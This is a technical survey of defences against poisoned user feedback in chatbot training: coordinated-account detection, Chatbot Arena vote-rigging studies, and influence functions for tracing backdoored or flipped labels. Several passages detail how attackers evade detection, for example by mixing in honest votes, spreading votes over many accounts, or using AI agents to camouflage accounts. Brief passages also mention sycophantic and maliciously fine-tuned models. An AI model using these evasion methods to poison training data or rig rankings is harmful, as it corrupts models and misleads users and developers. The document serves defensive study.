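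That guarantee limits how much fraud can stay hidden, since any group much denser than the set FRAUDAR returns would contradict it. Hooi, Shin and colleagues (2017) calculate this limit for TripAdvisor in *Graph-Based Fraud Detection in the Face of Camouflage*. To stay hidden, 50 fake accounts that target between 100 and 1,000 products must post fewer than 2% of the possible reviews, which means fewer than 100 reviews for 100 products.

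The limit was looser on three other datasets. It depended mostly on the density of the densest honest group, because fraud has to stand out against that group.

The 2017 study tested FRAUDAR on Amazon reviews by adding 200 fake accounts and 200 targets to a set of 2,000 real users and products. FRAUDAR found the fake accounts with an F-score (a combined measure of detection rate and precision) above 0.95 once they had posted at least 4% of the possible reviews of the targets, or eight per account. Camouflage and the use of real users' accounts made little difference.

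The evidence from live data is less clear. On a Twitter graph with 1.47 billion follows, FRAUDAR flagged 4,031 accounts that followed most of the same 4,313 others. In a sample judged by people who didn't know which accounts were flagged, 57% of the flagged followers were found to be fraudulent, deleted or suspended, compared with 25% of unflagged accounts with similar numbers of followers. Many of the remaining flagged accounts may have been fraudulent too, but a company that deleted all flagged accounts' ratings on this evidence would risk losing genuine ones.

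### Tests against known campaigns

Most of these methods use a high similarity threshold because their designers seldom had a list of accounts known to be coordinated to tune it on. Twitter later published such lists for state-backed influence campaigns. In *Unmasking the Web of Deceit*, Luceri, Pantè and colleagues (2023) used these lists to test the usual approach on campaigns from six countries, comparing the campaign accounts with ordinary users who had discussed the same subjects at the same time.

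The results are disappointing. They are reported as AUC, the chance that a method scores a randomly chosen campaign account above a randomly chosen ordinary one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| What the accounts share | AUC with thresholds from earlier work | AUC with the best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid reposts of the same users | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Reposts of the same posts | 0.55 | 0.69 |
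| Links to the same pages | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Sequences of hashtags | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Similar text | 0.47 | 0.52 |

Luceri and colleagues also tried synchronised posting times but left them out because they were of little use. Combining the five kinds of link into one graph and looking for the most central accounts raised the AUC to 0.84. Training a classifier on labelled examples raised it to 0.95.

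Even the better figures may overstate performance. The study collected at most 100 posts per ordinary user but the complete history of each campaign account. In the Chinese data, that was about 46 posts per ordinary user and 2,700 per campaign account. Accounts with more posts have more chances to overlap with others, so some of the apparent success could come from the difference in post counts alone. Campaign accounts were also far more common in the data than they would be in a company's feedback, which makes high precision easier to reach.

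*On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis* (2020) describes a method that reliably distinguished known kinds of campaign from ordinary coordinated activity on Twitter, but performed worse on new kinds of campaign and on legitimate community activity. A chatbot developer would face both problems from the start and would have no past campaigns to learn from.

Later work, such as *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025), continues to combine signals, in this case timing and several networks. It is still unclear how much one can infer from similar behaviour, and *Beyond Interaction Patterns* (2025) examines claims that different states' Twitter campaigns were coordinating with each other.

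### Campaigns with a single target

CopyCatch depends on sellers of page likes having to reuse the same accounts for their many customers. With its example values, an attacker can use all 1,000 accounts on up to four pages at once without meeting the definition of a suspicious group. Someone who wants a chatbot to recommend one product has only one target, so their accounts could escape detection.

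FRAUDAR also misses campaigns aimed at a single target. If 40 accounts act on one target, there are 40 links among 41 points, so the density is just under 1 even without the popularity weights. If 40 accounts each act on the same ten targets, there are 400 links among 50 points, and the density is 8. Hooi and colleagues chose this measure partly to avoid repeatedly returning one very popular target and its fans, which is sensible on a social network but also causes FRAUDAR to miss single-target campaigns.

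If each account may contribute only one label per topic, no two accounts can share more than one cell on the attacker's topic, so the pairwise signal disappears. The cap is still worth having, but the developer then has to monitor each topic's total ratings instead of comparing pairs of accounts. In the example with evenly spread ratings, each topic receives 800 ratings a month, give or take about 28, so 200 extra ratings would be a large jump. Real topics vary far more from month to month, which makes such a jump harder to detect. On an obscure question, a few poisoned ratings can form a majority while barely changing the total.

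A developer can recover some of the signal by splitting the target into narrower topics. Accounting programs, invoicing and tax software are different topics, and a campaign to get the product recommended for all three has to leave feedback on each.

### Inferring the target from private conversations

On a social network, the target is a page or a post with an ID. Conversations with a chatbot are private, and two of them rarely contain exactly the same answer. The developer therefore has to decide which conversations have the same target before it can count the overlap between accounts.

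Having a language model write down the claim each label supports, and then grouping those claims, would probably work better than clustering the conversations by embedding. Embedding clusters, which Meta uses to prune near-duplicate prompts, show the topic of a conversation but not what the rater wanted. Grouping by claim should put an upvote for "two weeks" and a downvote for "three days" on the rice question in the same group, which matters because the attack by Hillel and colleagues used both upvotes and downvotes.

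Grouping feedback by claim is also hard to evade by rewording, because an attacker can vary the question but must still reward answers that favour the same claim.

Broader topic groups produce more chance matches. In the earlier example, using 500 topics instead of 5,000 raises the number of pairs that share two cells by chance from 123 to about 12,000, and about five pairs share three. With 50,000 narrower topics, only about one pair shares two. But narrow groups can split a campaign. If the grouping scatters the attacker's conversations at random over ten groups, two accounts that acted together in five different hours will match only 0.5 times on average. Running the analysis at two or three group sizes is a reasonable precaution, though each extra run adds false alarms.

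The nearest available evidence on grouping by meaning comes from Luceri and colleagues, and it is a reason for modest expectations. Similar text was the weakest of their five signals and barely beat guessing. Their task was not quite the same, though, because they linked accounts whenever a single pair of posts was similar, in a setting where everyone was discussing the same subjects, and did not consider what the posts supported.

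Timing is probably also a weaker signal for chatbots. The SynchroTrap paper attributes synchrony to the attackers' costs. Their machines and labour are limited, and their customers order a certain number of likes within a certain number of days. Someone who wants to influence a chatbot's training doesn't know the deadline and gains nothing from finishing by a particular day.

With AI agents, camouflage takes almost no work. An agent can keep an account busy with ordinary questions for months, rate the answers sensibly and vary when it is active. This favours methods like FRAUDAR, whose score doesn't fall when camouflage is added, over plain similarity. The attacker still needs accounts and network addresses, and the agents still have to reward the same claim. Agents working for honest users will also add noise. If thousands of them run a similar task at the top of every hour and report whether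 the answer worked, their feedback will be synchronised even though nobody coordinated it.

### Schools, workplaces and other honest groups

Genuine users can look like a coordinated campaign. Suppose 30 pupils working on the same worksheet ask the chatbot the same question between ten and eleven, all from the school's single IP address, and most upvote the answer because it is what they needed. Their votes share a target, an hour, a network and a label. If this happens every Tuesday, they also show the repeated overlap that is supposed to separate campaigns from coincidence.

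Workplaces produce similar patterns, for example when a company trains new staff on the same prompts. Far more people than that can share an IP address. Cao and colleagues found a few addresses that each served more than 100,000 Facebook users a day, probably including mobile networks and public access points. An IP match can therefore help confirm an existing suspicion, but it is a poor reason to suspect accounts in the first place.

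Some honest groups do coordinate. For example, members of a patients' association might agree to downvote an outdated answer about their illness. They fit the usual definition of a campaign, except that they aren't pretending to be strangers and their feedback would improve the model. A graph of accounts doesn't show the difference between them and a company's marketing staff.

The content of the labels can help with this. The pupils upvoted an answer that a judge model would also rate highly, but an answer's quality can't explain why forty accounts all upvote the same false claim. FRAUDAR can use this kind of evidence because its full formula lets the developer give each account a suspicion score and each link a weight. A label that the judge disputes could then add more to the density. However, this would make the patients' association look more suspicious if the judge shares the model's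 outdated belief, so a person with the right knowledge still has to review such clusters.

### Acting on a cluster, and the cost to privacy

When CopyCatch detected an account, Facebook removed some of its likes from the past month and barred it from liking pages for the next month. With SynchroTrap, Facebook cancelled only the actions that matched an action by every other account in the cluster, which spared the genuine activity of people with hijacked accounts. This narrower response is better suited to feedback, because many of the accounts in these campaigns belonged to real people.

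A milder option is to limit how many labels each cluster can contribute. If the developer keeps at most ten labels per cluster and topic, a campaign's 200 labels shrink to ten. If the cluster turns out to be a school class, the limit loses little information, because 30 pupils' ratings of nearly the same answer add little beyond what ten would provide. It loses more with the patients' association, whose members may be the only people rating that topic.

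These methods require the company to link each person's ratings together and then link people with each other. Once the conversations are grouped, neither step needs names or the conversations' text. CopyCatch used only accounts, pages and times, and a chatbot developer could use only a pseudonym, a group number and an hour. Even so, twenty topics over a month can reveal an illness, a religion or a plan to change jobs, and links between accounts can reveal who attends the same school or belongs to the same union.

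The company can limit the exposure by comparing targets and times first, discarding every link below the threshold as soon as the run ends, and checking IP addresses only for clusters that already look suspicious. It would still have to store the addresses for as long as it holds the feedback, in case it finds a suspicious cluster later.

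## What vote manipulation on Chatbot Arena shows about detecting dishonest raters

Chatbot Arena, the public comparison site from the first section, is the closest tested substitute for feedback on a private chatbot. A visitor types a prompt and reads answers from two unnamed models. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), the visitor then votes for one of four options (A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad) and learns the models' names only afterwards. The site uses all the votes to compute a Bradley-Terry score for each model and ranks the models by score.

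Chatbot Arena's voters are anonymous and their labels are subjective, like those of users clicking a thumbs button. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, had graduate students fact-check the answers in a sample of comparisons. The students agreed with the voters 73–83% of the time and with each other 79–90% of the time. Agreement can be far lower on open-ended questions. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, by Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), four committed students had unlimited time to rate answers to questions such as how to improve the education system, yet they often agreed little better than chance. A dishonest voter can therefore avoid detection by asking open-ended questions.

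People also have reasons to cheat. A high rank is good advertising for a model's developer, and gamblers can bet on the ranking. For example, Polymarket's *Best AI model on June 20* (2026) paid out according to the Arena leaderboard. Votes can also reach training, since Arena's *How It Works* says the company shares some visitor feedback with developers to help them build better models.

### How many votes it takes to move a model

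To promote a model, an attacker first has to recognise its answers. Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, showed that hiding the models' names does little to prevent this. They collected answers from 22 models and trained simple classifiers on word counts. With well-chosen prompts, the classifiers distinguished a target model's answers from those of the other models with over 95% accuracy.

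The team then used a copy of the site's records, containing 1.67 million votes, to simulate an attacker who votes only when the target model seems to be present. Six of the eight possible one-place moves among the top five models took fewer than 1,000 votes, and the hardest took 3,125. Low-ranked models, which have fewer honest votes, were easier to move.

| Simulated move | Dishonest votes | Prompts submitted |
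|---|---|---|
| 5th place to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th place to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th place to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |
| 129th place to 79th | 1,304 | 85,000 |

The attacker needs about 65 prompts for each vote on the target model because the site chooses which models to compare, and a given model appears in fewer than 2% of comparisons.

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found a way around this limit. The site computes all the scores together, so a vote between two other models can help the target, for example by lowering a rival just above it. In simulations with 20,000 new votes, attackers who voted only on the target raised it by about four places on average, while those who voted on every comparison raised it by about ten.

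Both studies assumed that the historical votes were honest, as did earlier, smaller simulations by Zhao and colleagues, which used 55,000 votes on 64 models. When they made 10% of the votes random, two of three test models moved by five places, one up and one down. With 10% dishonest votes, all three rose by at least four places. Careless votes can therefore distort a ranking nearly as much as dishonest ones, although they don't consistently favour any model.

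### A likelihood test for one voter

Huang and colleagues propose a test that asks how surprising an account's votes would be if they came from an ordinary visitor. Past votes supply the probability $P(x_i)$ that an ordinary visitor would cast the account's $i$-th vote. The test adds up the surprise over all $n$ votes:

$$T = -2\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln P(x_i).$$

The developer then simulates many honest users who see the same comparisons, and flags the account if fewer than 1% of them score as high as it did.

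Suppose that in every comparison one model is the favourite, with 70% of honest voters choosing it. A vote for the favourite adds 0.71 to $T$ and a vote for the underdog adds 2.41, so the test amounts to counting underdog votes. The most suspicious record an account with three votes can have is three votes for the underdog. An honest user would produce that record with a probability of $0.3^3$, or 2.7%, which is above the 1% limit, so the test can't flag any account with only three votes.

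The next table extends this example. A random voter picks each model half the time. The partial cheat votes honestly four times out of five and deliberately picks the underdog the fifth time.

| Votes by the account | Underdog votes needed for a flag | Honest users flagged | Random voters flagged | Partial cheats flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Cannot flag | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 8 | 0.2% | 5% | 2% |
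| 30 | 16 | 0.6% | 43% | 20% |
| 100 | 42 | 0.7% | 96% | 69% |

The test works well on accounts with a hundred votes, but the 477,322 users in the simulation data cast 1.67 million votes, an average of 3.5 each. An attacker who needs 3,127 votes could cast three from each of 1,043 accounts, and the test would flag none of them.

An attacker can also keep a single account and imitate honest voters. On a site with 129 models, the target appears in about 1.6% of comparisons. If the attacker votes like an honest user in the rest, the account's share of underdog votes rises only from 30% to about 31%. The test would flag such an account about 1% of the time after 100 votes, barely more often than an honest one. In simulations by Huang and colleagues, the test caught attackers who voted at random when the target was absent, but attackers who copied the public ranking easily avoided detection.

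The developer can do better by guessing how cheats vote, then dividing the likelihood of an account's votes under that pattern by their likelihood under the honest one. If cheats vote at random, each underdog vote multiplies this ratio by 0.5/0.3, or 1.67, and each vote for the favourite multiplies it by 0.71. Three underdog votes give a ratio of 4.6. If one account in 1,000 belongs to a random voter, an account with those three votes still has only about a 1 in 200 chance of belonging to one.

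Huang and colleagues suggest adding a little noise to the published scores to make cheaters' votes more predictable. An attacker who follows the published ranking would then vote differently from honest voters, who judge the answers themselves. In simulations, adding more noise made cheaters easier to catch but made the public ranking less accurate.

### The test that Arena built

The platform's own method is similar. For each vote, Chiang and colleagues use earlier votes on the same pair of models to compute a number $p_i$, which is small when few earlier voters voted the same way. They add up $-2\ln p_i$ over the account's votes and flag the account if the total exceeds a threshold at any of five randomly chosen moments in its first 100 votes. The random timing makes it harder for a cheater to vote honestly only when the check runs. *SciArena* (2025), a similar site for questions about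 scientific literature, adopted the same test.

Chiang and colleagues tried the test on 25 anomalous users, picked by hand for behaviour such as typing "hi" 100 times, and 25 normal users with at least 50 votes each. At the stricter of two settings, it flagged 13 of the anomalous users and 1 of the normal ones, a true-positive rate of 52% and a false-positive rate of 4%. They describe a true-positive rate of 90%, but that seems to be the share of flagged users who were anomalous. The anomalous users were also fairly crude cases, and most of those the test missed behaved oddly only some of the time.

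Part of the weakness comes from the formula. The threshold rises by roughly two for each vote, and a vote adds more than two to the total only if fewer than 37% of earlier voters on that pair made the same choice. An account that always backs a slightly weaker model could therefore vote thousands of times without being flagged. As printed, the formula also gives every vote for the first model in a pair a $p_i$ of 1, so those votes add nothing to the total.

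Both tests need an up-to-date baseline for normal voting. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* reports that people's standards have risen, so a baseline from two years ago could make today's honest voters look odd.

### Duplicate checks and vote filtering

Min and colleagues tested three defences against their own attacks. The simplest discards an account's next 200 votes after a set number of identical choices in a row, because an attacker who abstains or votes "tie" whenever the target model is absent produces long runs of the same choice. Even when the limit was 100 identical choices, this removed 80% of the gain from an attacker who always abstained, but attackers can avoid the check by varying their choices.

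The second defence, the likelihood test, detected the stronger of the two main attacks until the attacker mixed in about 20% ordinary votes. The detection rate then fell to 20%, while the attacker lost less than 15% of the gain in rank. The other attack was hard to detect even without ordinary votes mixed in.

*Vote filtering* discards any vote that contradicts the historical scores too strongly. It ignores which account cast the vote, so using more accounts doesn't help the attacker. The strictest setting drops a vote for the underdog whenever the scores give the favourite more than a 70% chance of winning. Under that setting, the two main attacks still gained six and seven places, compared with ten and nine under the loosest.

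A 70% chance of winning corresponds to a gap of about 147 points on the site's rating scale, so the filter never removes a vote between models that are closer than that. Most of the votes that decide whether a model moves up one place are probably between models this close. The filter also discards many honest votes. If the favourite has a 75% chance of winning, a quarter of the honest votes on that pair go to the other model, and the filter removes all of them. The remaining votes all go to the favourite, which makes it look stronger than it is and reinforces the existing ranking.

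### The platform's safeguards and record

Huang and colleagues, who worked with the Arena team, mostly propose defences meant to make cheating more expensive. Without any defences, the main cost they count is about $440 for the answers used to train the classifiers. Requiring logins tied to an email address or phone number raises the price of each account, and rate limits force the attacker to buy more accounts. The site could also ignore prompts it has seen before, so the attacker would need new training data for each prompt, at about $2.20. At that price, the 206,000 prompts needed to move a model from fifth place to first would cost roughly $450,000. This estimate is probably too high, because an attacker may not need new training data for every prompt. The classifier that Min and colleagues trained to recognise 25 models was right about 79% of the time on prompts it had never seen.

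By the time of the study, Chatbot Arena had bot detection, rate limits and a check for malicious users, and it was adding logins and further bot checks. In October 2024, Zhao and colleagues got past the bot checks and submitted 100 automated votes to the live site, voting "tie" each time to avoid distorting the ranking.

Current practice is harder to judge from outside. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, now superseded, named attacks using many fake identities as a concern and announced plans for statistical checks and optional logins. Arena's April policy (2026) requires at least 1,000 votes before a model appears on the leaderboard. It describes no checks on voters, but the company may be keeping any such checks secret.

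Huang and colleagues include a note from the Arena team saying that it knew of no attempt to manipulate the leaderboard at the time. An anonymous internet user has since claimed to have used automated votes to raise a model's rank and made more than $10,000 betting on the result. The platform disputed this and said it filters such votes, and the public evidence doesn't settle who was right.

The best-documented incident did not depend on dishonest voters. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 in 2025 that was tuned to appeal to voters. It ranked second, and its answers were expressive and full of emoji, a style that the publicly released version lacked. Arena now requires developers who want a leaderboard score before a model's public release to confirm in writing that the tested version is the one they intend to release.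 None of the voter checks would have helped, because people sincerely preferred those answers, as they did those of the flattering version of GPT-4o.

### What carries over to training data

Detecting dishonest raters in user feedback also requires many votes per account, which conflicts with capping the number of labels each account can contribute to training. If the cap is five, the likelihood test in the earlier example flags only accounts that chose the underdog all five times, so it catches just 3% of random voters. The developer can avoid this conflict by running the test on all of an account's ratings, including those the cap keeps out of training.

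Pooling ratings from linked accounts also helps. If shared targets and timing have already linked 40 accounts with three ratings each, the test can use all 120 ratings and would almost always detect random voting. But the link must come from evidence other than the ratings being tested. If the developer groups accounts because their ratings look odd, the group will fail the test even when every member is honest.

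The baseline is much harder to transfer. Arena's 1.67 million votes covered only 6,895 pairs of models, or about 242 votes per pair. But a chatbot's answers are mostly unique, so the developer has no record of how other people rated the same text. A reward model or judge model has to supply the expected label, and the test inherits its mistakes. If a pharmacist regularly corrects errors that this model also makes, each correction looks like another underdog vote, and the apparent evidence of dishonesty grows with every helpful rating. Running the test separately for each specialist topic, with a baseline from trusted experts, would reduce this problem at some expense.

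A feedback attacker can also pick any topic and ask the chatbot about it directly, while someone promoting a model on Arena has to wait for it to appear. The small model that Hillel and colleagues attacked produced the desired false claim in 68% of attempts, so 100 upvotes would take about 150 prompts, compared with about 6,500 on Arena. Hiding the model's name wouldn't stop the attacker, who cares about what the answer says. The attacker also has far fewer honest labels to outweigh on an obscure topic than on a well-known Arena model.

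This freedom makes testing the whole account less useful. In the earlier example, the account gave 95 honest ratings and five poisoned ones on a single topic, and the test would flag it only about 5% of the time. Comparing each topic's ratings across all accounts with that topic's history would be more likely to catch this attack, provided the topic has enough history.

Chatbot developers have one advantage over Arena because they don't have to publish a ranking that attackers can imitate. But Arena can recover from a mistake more easily. If it finds a dishonest account months later, it can delete the account's votes and recompute the scores, whereas a chatbot developer has to retrain the model.

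## Tracing a bad behaviour back to labels with influence functions

A developer who retrains a model to undo poisoned feedback has to decide which labels to leave out. Judge models and account checks give only indirect evidence, because a wrong label from a suspicious account may have had almost no effect on the model. Influence functions, a statistical technique from the 1970s, give a more direct estimate of which labels pushed the model towards the bad behaviour.

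Each label gets an *influence score*, which estimates how a chosen measure of the model's behaviour would change if that label had slightly more or less weight. The estimate uses gradients, which are lists giving the rate at which a loss rises as each parameter increases. The developer computes a separate gradient for each label using the trained model, so tracing can begin only after at least a trial training run.

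### The influence score

Write $\ell_i(\theta)$ for the loss on label $i$ when the model has parameters $\theta$, and

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \ell_j(\theta)$$

for the average over all $n$ labels. Training looks for the parameters $\theta^*$ that make $L$ as small as possible. If label $i$ gets a little extra weight $\varepsilon$, the best parameters shift to

$$\theta(\varepsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \big[L(\theta) + \varepsilon\,\ell_i(\theta)\big].$$

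At a minimum the slope is zero, so $\nabla L(\theta(\varepsilon)) + \varepsilon \nabla \ell_i(\theta(\varepsilon)) = 0$. Differentiating this equation with respect to $\varepsilon$ and then setting $\varepsilon$ to zero gives

$$H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} + \nabla \ell_i(\theta^*) = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla \ell_i(\theta^*),$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $L$ at $\theta^*$. The developer also has to choose a measure of behaviour, $f(\theta)$. The usual choice is the average loss on a *trusted validation set*, a small set of examples labelled by people the developer trusts. By the chain rule, the influence score of label $i$ is

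$$\mathcal{I}_i = -\nabla f(\theta^*)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla \ell_i(\theta^*).$$

Each part of the formula has a plain meaning:

- $\nabla \ell_i$ describes how hard the label pushes on each parameter.
- $H^{-1}$ converts the push into movement. Where the other labels hold a parameter firmly in place, the loss curves steeply and the same push moves it less.
- $\nabla f$ describes how much that movement matters for the behaviour in question.
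- The minus sign is there because training moves the parameters downhill, against the gradient.

A positive score means that giving the label more weight would raise the loss on the trusted examples, so the label is harmful by that measure. Removing a label takes away its $1/n$ share of the average, which corresponds to $\varepsilon = -1/n$, so the predicted change in $f$ is $-\mathcal{I}_i/n$.

The derivation also works without a reward model. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) gives the same score for the DPO loss, so a developer who trains the chat model directly on preference pairs can use it too.

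### A worked case with ten labels

In a simple example, ten users compare two answers. Nine labels favour the first answer, and the tenth is flipped, so it favours the second. The reward model has a single parameter $d$, the first answer's score minus the second's. The Bradley-Terry loss is smallest when $\sigma(d)$, the predicted probability that a user prefers the first answer, equals the share of labels favouring it, so training ends with $\sigma(d) = 0.9$ and $d \approx 2.2$.

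At that point an honest label has a gradient of $-(1-0.9) = -0.1$ and the flipped label has a gradient of $+0.9$. The Hessian is $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$. A trusted example that agrees with the majority has the same gradient as an honest label, −0.1. The flipped label's influence score is therefore

$$-(-0.1) \times \frac{1}{0.09} \times 0.9 = +1.0,$$

and each honest label's score is

$$-(-0.1) \times \frac{1}{0.09} \times (-0.1) \approx -0.11.$$

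| | Influence score | Predicted change in trusted loss if removed | Change after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped label | +1.0 | −0.100 | −0.105 |
| Each honest label | −0.11 | +0.011 | +0.012 |

The ten scores add up to zero because the labels' pushes balance at the end of training.

The close match for the flipped label is partly luck. The formula predicts that removing it will widen the gap $d$ from 2.2 to 3.2, but the nine remaining labels are unanimous, so retraining would keep widening the gap without limit. The two figures for the loss agree only because the loss was already small and can't fall below zero. Influence scores describe the effect of slightly changing a label's weight, and deleting the only label that limited the gap is a much larger change.

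The score also doesn't indicate why someone gave a label. The tenth label would get +1.0 whether it came from an attacker, someone who pressed the wrong button, or the one pharmacist who knew the other nine were wrong.

### Making the calculation affordable

The Hessian has one row and one column for every parameter. In the ten-label case it is a single number, but for a model with 8 billion parameters it would have about $6 \times 10^{19}$ entries. A matrix that size is too large to store, let alone invert.

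Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, made the calculation practical for a reward model built on Llama-3-8B. They trained only a small set of added parameters, a common technique called LoRA, which left 42 million numbers to track. The Hessian for those would still take about 7 petabytes to store, so they used an approximation called DataInf to avoid it. (This is not the team that studied vote rigging on Chatbot Arena.)

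DataInf treats the Hessian as an average of simple matrices, one per label, plus a small constant $\lambda$. Inverting each simple matrix is easy. DataInf inverts them one at a time and averages the results, whereas the exact method would average first and then invert. If $v_j$ is the gradient of label $j$ and $u$ is the gradient of the behaviour measure, the approximation is

$$H^{-1}u \approx \frac{1}{n\lambda}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(u - \frac{v_j \cdot u}{\lambda + v_j \cdot v_j}\,v_j\right).$$

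DataInf needs only dot products between gradients, but it can be quite inaccurate. In the ten-label case with $\lambda = 0.01$, the exact inverse is 10 and DataInf gives about 45. With a single parameter, this error doesn't change the ranking, because it multiplies every score by the same factor. With millions of parameters, it can distort some directions more than others and so change which labels rank highest. The known bound on DataInf's worst-case error grows with the square of the number of parameters in a layer. Nobody can measure the actual error on a large model, because that would require the exact calculation.

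Storing the gradients is the next obstacle, because one label's gradient takes 160 MB and 100,000 labels would need 15.6 TB. Min, Lee and colleagues compressed each gradient by shuffling its entries, flipping the signs of roughly half of them at random, splitting the list into 65,536 equal bins and summing each bin. Two gradients compressed with the same shuffle and sign flips keep roughly the same dot product, because the unwanted cross terms have random signs and mostly cancel. Compression shrinks each gradient to 256 KB and all 100,000 to 24.4 GB.

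Compressing 100,000 gradients took 11.1 hours, after which the team could compute all the influence scores in 92 seconds. DataInf without compression took 28.8 hours and detected biased labels about equally well. At the same rate, a dataset the size of Meta's million hearts examples would take about 111 hours to compress. The developer can reuse the compressed gradients to trace another behaviour in the same reward model, but a new reward model requires new gradients.

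*Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) uses stronger compression to reduce the storage further. It checks its scores by removing up to 300 blocks of training text and retraining GPT-2, a small language model from 2019.

### A test on 15,000 preference pairs

Min, Lee and colleagues ran the most relevant test of influence scores on human feedback. They took 15,000 preference pairs from the helpfulness part of Anthropic-HH and flipped some labels to imitate a biased rater. In one experiment the flips favoured the longer answer, and in the other they favoured the answer that two language models rated as more sycophantic. They then trained a reward model on the altered data and tried to find the flipped labels using influence scores.

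Each bias had its own trusted set. The length set contained pairs in which the better answer was shorter, and the sycophancy set contained pairs in which it was less flattering.

| | Length bias | Sycophancy bias |
|---|---|---|
| Share of labels flipped | 6.56% | 4.17% |
| Pairs in the trusted set | 2,629 | 171 |
| AUC of influence scores | 0.800 | 0.711 |
| AUC of the best simpler score | 0.616 | 0.585 |
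| False-positive rate at a detection rate of 80% | 34% | 51% |
| Share of flagged labels that were flipped, at that setting | 14% | 6% |

The simpler scores included two kinds of outlier check and the reward model's confidence in the recorded choice. Influence scores beat all of them by a wide margin. They also beat GPT-4o, which judged which answer was more helpful after seeing three worked examples. At the same false-positive rate, influence scores had a detection rate 5.3% higher for length bias and 14.8% higher for sycophancy. Showing GPT-4o up to 50 examples didn't improve its results. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a current model might well close the 5.3% gap for length bias.

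The last two rows of the table are less encouraging. To catch 80% of the labels flipped towards sycophancy, a developer would have to flag half of all the honest labels, and only about one in 16 flagged labels would be poisoned. Poisoned labels were also fairly common here. If there were only 100 in 100,000, as in the first section's example, the same setting would be useless as an automatic filter, because it would flag about 51,000 honest labels along with 80 poisoned ones.

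Influence scores are more useful for deciding which labels people should read first. The team scored the original Anthropic-HH labels, with no planted flips, and gave the 100 most harmful to human reviewers. The reviewers judged 47 wrong, 38 right and 15 too close to call. Among 100 labels chosen at random, 13 were wrong, so reviewers who start with the most harmful labels find mistakes more than three times as fast. Some of the "honest" labels in the table were therefore real errors, and the false-positive rates are probably a little too high.

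The trusted set matters as much as the formula. When Min, Lee and colleagues replaced their own trusted pairs with pairs from HelpSteer2, a different public dataset, the AUC fell to 0.620, hardly better than using the reward model's confidence. A mixed set that didn't isolate the bias also did worse than the targeted one. About 50 examples were enough for a targeted set.

The team also tried correcting the data by flipping the labels with the highest scores and retraining. With length bias, flipping the top 9.84% raised the reward model's accuracy on the trusted pairs from 50% to 64%, above the 59% of a model trained on the unaltered data. But accuracy on pairs where the longer answer was better fell from 45% to 38%, because the correction had begun to create the opposite bias. The experiment deserves little weight in any case, because the model trained on the unaltered data got only 49%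 of all the validation pairs right, about the same as guessing.

None of these labels were poisoned feedback in the strict sense. The flipped labels covered every topic and reflected one general preference, whereas a poisoning campaign might target a single product. Such a campaign could be easier to trace if trusted examples about that product are available, and impossible otherwise.

### Starting from a bad answer

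Sometimes the developer has no trusted set, only a bad answer that a user has reported. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that starts from such an answer, called Representation Gradient Tracing. It uses the model's internal numbers at a single layer rather than gradients over the model's parameters. For each training example, the method takes the internal numbers at the last word-piece of the prompt, which summarise what the model has read. It then takes the gradient of the loss with respect to the internal numbers at the first word-piece of the answer, which shows how they would have to change to produce that answer. Together, these two lists of numbers form the example's signature. The developer computes the same signature for the bad answer and ranks the training examples by how similar their signatures are to it.

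The researchers planted bad examples in small training sets for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and looked at the 100 highest-ranked examples each time.

| What the researchers planted | Share of training set | Planted examples in top 100, Representation Gradient Tracing | Planted examples in top 100, DataInf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to harmful requests | 5% | 98–100% | 0–13% |
| A backdoor with a trigger word | 5% | 99.9–100% | 3–7% |
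| False facts about silver or Canada | 10% | 88–98% | 23–39% |

The new method took 22 minutes on a 7B model, while DataInf took over ten hours. It also worked on a 70B model that was too large for DataInf.

On harmful requests, DataInf did worse than random selection in two of the three models, which is surprising because Min, Lee and colleagues relied on the same approximation. Li and colleagues point out that short answers tend to have larger gradients, which can push them up the ranking regardless of content. A reward model's loss on a preference pair doesn't average over the words of an answer, so it is probably less affected. Min, Lee and colleagues also averaged over many trusted pairs, while this test started from one bad answer at a time.

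The near-perfect figures also call for some caution, because an ordinary text search might have found many of the planted examples. They looked very different from the clean ones, shared a trigger word with the bad answer, or were all about silver or Canada. The study compared its method only with other gradient methods, and it didn't test preference labels. In a preference pair, the internal numbers at the end of the prompt are the same whichever answer the user preferred, so half of the signature would contain no information about the label.

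### Starting from a concept

A single bad answer also contains a lot that is unrelated to what makes it bad. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that had learned to give malicious advice. When asked about revenge, it recommended a weapon and also mentioned identity checks and free speech laws. Ordinary influence functions traced this answer to training data about legal terms, tax relief and restaurants.

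Their remedy is to change the behaviour measure $f$. Instead of the loss on one answer, they use the strength of a concept inside the model. Researchers can often find a direction $\mathbf{v}$ in a model's internal numbers that corresponds to a trait such as malice or sycophancy, for example by comparing answers that show the trait with answers that don't. The influence score then becomes

$$\mathcal{I}_i = \nabla f_{\mathbf{v}}^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla \ell_i,$$

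where $f_{\mathbf{v}}$ is the amount of activity along $\mathbf{v}$ when the model reads a test example. With this measure, the advice about revenge led back to training data about crime, oppression and conspiracy theories.

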